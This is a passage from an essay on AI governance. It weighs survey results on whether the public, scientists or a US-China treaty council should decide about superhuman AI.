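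Most people seem to want more than this. In *AI Principles*, 69% preferred a statement that AI must not concentrate control in a few hands and that the public should guide big decisions about its role, while 16% preferred one that accepted concentration in exchange for faster progress. Separately, 66% agreed that decisions about how AI transforms society should require democratic support, and 10% disagreed. Since 83% agreed that humanity must stay in control, at least 49% agreed with both principles. In October 2025, concentration of power was also among the most widely accepted reasons against superhuman AI.

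But fewer people strongly agreed that decisions should require democratic support (40%) than that humanity must remain in control (67%). The choice between the two statements also combined several ideas, so someone who only dislikes monopolies could be among the 69%.

The most serious objection to the fourth premise is that when people can choose who decides, they often choose experts. In October 2025, around half named scientific organisations. Someone who wants scientists to decide may still want the public to be in charge, if she expects the scientists to act for everyone. But a panel of scientists that nobody can vote out isn't the public, and the difference would become obvious if the panel approved superhuman AI while most people still opposed it.

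The proposed treaty has a similar problem. Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China the first seats on the council that governs it. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the treaty is meant to put into practice, requires strong public buy-in before anyone lifts the ban. Unless the council had to hold something like a referendum, two governments could decide between themselves that the public had bought in.
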